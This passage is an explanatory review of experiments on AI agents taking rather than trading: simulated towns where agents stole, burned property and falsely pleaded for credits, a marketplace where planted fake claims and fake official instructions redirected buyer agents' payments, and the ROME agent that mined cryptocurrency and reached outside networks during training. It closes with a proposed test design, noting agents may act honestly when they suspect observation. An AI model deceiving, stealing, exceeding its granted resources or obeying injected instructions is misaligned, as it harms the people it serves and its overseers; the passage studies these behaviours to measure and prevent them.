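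The town's rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception. The instructions warned that stealing was illegal and risky, but the software allowed it. Four towns each used a single model and the fifth used a mixture of all four:

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes (theft, arson, punching) | Confirmed false pleas for credits | Credits each agent gave per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18 | 0.81 |
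| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Many, rising throughout | 3 | 1.40 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Many in the first four days | 4 | No survivors |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 | No survivors |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 7 | 4.44 |

Only 24 of the 237 crimes in the mixed town were thefts, and two agents running on Gemini committed 20 of them. Agents there also gave and paid each other credits, which would have totaled about 200 over the 15 days even if only the three survivors had done so. To match that, the thefts would have had to bring in an average of more than eight credits, when each agent started with three.

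The town of Claude agents had no thefts, but it had the most confirmed fraud. An agent would tell one neighbour after another that it had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent it one, when the town's records showed that it still had some. The neighbours gave willingly but on false information, so this was taking rather than exchange. A test that counted only thefts would have missed this fraud.

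Akkil and colleagues used another AI model to look for lies and then checked its findings against the records. They could confirm only 12 of the 28 suspected deceptions in the mixed town, and in some of the false alarms an agent had truthfully reported someone else's crime. Agents also talked about corruption far more often than they carried it out. Those in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes, but only two such deals went through in all five towns, and no agent completed a bribe.

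The other agents in a town may have affected how an agent behaved. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but three in the mixed one, including two thefts. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town and only 0.4% in the mixed one. But three crimes in more than 8,000 actions are too few to prove much, and the Grok town lasted only four days, so its agents lived under very different conditions. The figures come from one run of each town, although Akkil and colleagues report that repeat runs had broadly similar results.

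The set-up also encouraged trouble. One agent was told to "take what you can", another's role was to create conflict, and the instructions mentioned punching as a way to gain influence. But the first agent stole only once in the mixed town, so such prompts don't explain most of the thefts there.

A more serious problem is that nobody set a definite penalty for theft or probability of getting caught, so it is impossible to tell whether the agents could expect to gain more by stealing than by acting honestly.

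### Deception in the market

Deception can also turn an ordinary sale into a way of taking money. In Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers and their collaborators describe a simulated market where some agents buy meals or building work for customers and others sell for businesses. They measure what a customer gains from a purchase as

gain = V × F − P

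Here V is what the right purchase is worth to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets all the customer's requirements and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set V at twice the average price. If the meal a customer wants costs $10 on average, it is worth $20 to them. If they buy it for $9, they gain $11. But if they need parking and the restaurant has none, the purchase is worth nothing to them and they lose $9. The restaurant receives $9 either way, so a seller that can mislead buyers can get paid without providing what they want.

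To test how easily sellers could deceive a buyer's AI agent, the researchers wrote false claims into some sellers' descriptions. They invented awards and customer reviews, accused competitors of causing food poisoning, and added fake official instructions to the buyer's AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost never deceived, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to fool, and the fake instructions often led them to send every payment to the dishonest seller.

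The profit from fraud therefore depends on the buyer. A dishonest agent that could tell which model it was dealing with would profit most by lying to the weaker ones and being honest with the rest. Newer buyers may be harder to fool, but newer sellers may also be better at deceiving them. The sellers in this experiment did not invent their lies, unlike the models that lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench.

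Buyers also made honest competition less rewarding by accepting the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever accepting the third. A seller therefore gained more by answering quickly than by offering a better meal or a lower price. The simulated market also had no customer reviews or repeat business, so a cheated buyer could not use them to punish a seller later. A real market with both would give sellers more reason to be honest.

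When a search tool gave the buyers the three best matches and the sellers were honest, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got their customers close to the largest possible gain. Bansal and colleagues found evidence that agents can already buy competently and that others could exploit them.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

Outside these simulations, an agent has taken computing power from the people training it. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the development of ROME, an Alibaba model that writes and runs code. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the servers where ROME was training.

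The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept returning in different training runs, at times when the agent was using its tools and running code. The agent had tried to reach other parts of the company's network and had opened a connection to a computer outside it. It had also mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for its training, which means doing calculations that a cryptocurrency network rewards with new coins.

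ROME's task instructions did not include any of this, and the tasks did not require it. The team had given the agent the processors for one purpose and it used them for another, much as an employee might run a private business on the company's computers. This counts as taking by the definition used here because the owner had not agreed to it.

The agent's actions resemble the drive to acquire resources that Omohundro predicted, and the team called them "instrumental side effects" of training. But a training exercise ends when the task does, so the agent would probably have lost access to any wallet soon afterwards. Mining would not have helped it unless it could spend the coins. The team didn't report how much the agent mined, whether it received any coins, or who could have spent them.

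The agent may instead have repeated something it had learned. People who break into cloud servers often use them to mine cryptocurrency, so the large amounts of code and technical writing used to train a model would include many examples. The agent would still be dangerous to use, but its behavior would be weaker evidence that agents seek resources for goals of their own.

It is also hard to call this a choice of theft over trade. The agent already had the processors. In its account of the incident, the team mentions no budget for renting others and no way to ask permission to use these for something else. The agent's closest thing to an honest alternative was to continue the task it had been given.

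In response, the team created practice tasks that included temptations, such as changing protected system files as a shortcut, and examples of how to finish the work safely, then used both in further training. Such training could make an agent less likely to take things even when it would gain by doing so. The models of conflict leave out this effect by assuming that an agent cares only about its gains and losses.

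### What a fair test would look like

In most of these cases, agents were carrying out assigned tasks or trying to survive in a simulation, and many had no workable way to pay. A fair test would let an agent either buy something at a known price or steal it at a known risk.

Suppose an agent needs a block of computing time that is worth 100 credits to it. It can do paid work and buy the block for 60 credits, which leaves it 40 better off. It can also steal the block, using time in which it could have earned 10 credits. If it gets caught, it loses the block and pays a fine of 100. With a chance c of getting caught, it can expect theft to leave it better off by

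100(1 − c) − 10 − 100c = 90 − 200c

| Chance of getting caught | Expected gain from buying | Expected gain from stealing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 90 |
| 10% | 40 | 70 |
| 25% | 40 | 40 |
| 40% | 40 | 10 |

An agent that cared only about credits would steal when the risk was below 25% and buy when it was higher. This applies the inequality from the models of conflict to numbers that researchers could control. If they cut the price of the block from 60 credits to 20, such an agent would steal only when the risk was below 5%. Trials at different prices would show whether agents steal less when legal goods are cheaper.

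An agent that bought the block in every row would give up 50 credits when stealing carried no risk, so fear of punishment could not explain its honesty. An agent that stole in the last row would be acting against its own interest, perhaps because it had misunderstood the odds or was playing a criminal.

Many agents might fall somewhere in between. Suppose an agent steals when there is no risk but buys when the risk is 10%. Theft would gain it 50 credits more than buying in the first case and, on average, 30 more in the second, so it seems to need an extra gain of between 30 and 50 credits before it will steal. But it might just dislike gambling. Researchers could check by offering it a legal gamble with the same odds and amounts. If it accepted the gamble but still refused to steal at 10% risk, it would be avoiding theft itself.

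The test should also include deception, since the Claude agents that never stole still begged under false pretences. For example, the agent could get the block for 20 credits by falsely telling the seller that it worked for a hospital. This lie would carry a separate chance of discovery and a separate fine.

The instructions would need to describe all the options in neutral language. Calling a command "steal" practically prompts a well-trained model to refuse, while an instruction to survive by any means practically prompts it to steal. Because a single sentence about a game changed GPT-4o's behaviour so much, researchers should repeat the test with different wording. They would also need far more than six trials. If an agent never stole in 300 trials, its true rate of theft under those conditions would probably be below about 1%.

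Testing an agent that acts for itself would be harder, since most agents work towards goals that someone has given them. Researchers could train a model to value something its user had not asked for, then compare it with an ordinary model in the same market. They could also place each agent among honest neighbours in some trials and among thieves in others, to see whether it copies their behaviour.

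Even a well-designed test would have trouble offering an agent a risk-free opportunity to steal. An agent that suspects researchers are watching may behave honestly because it expects to be caught, whatever the instructions say about the odds. Its behavior would then look the same as that of an agent that would never steal. Researchers could look for signs of suspicion in the agent's written reasoning, or place the opportunity to steal within a long, otherwise ordinary job, but a capable agent might not reveal its suspicions.
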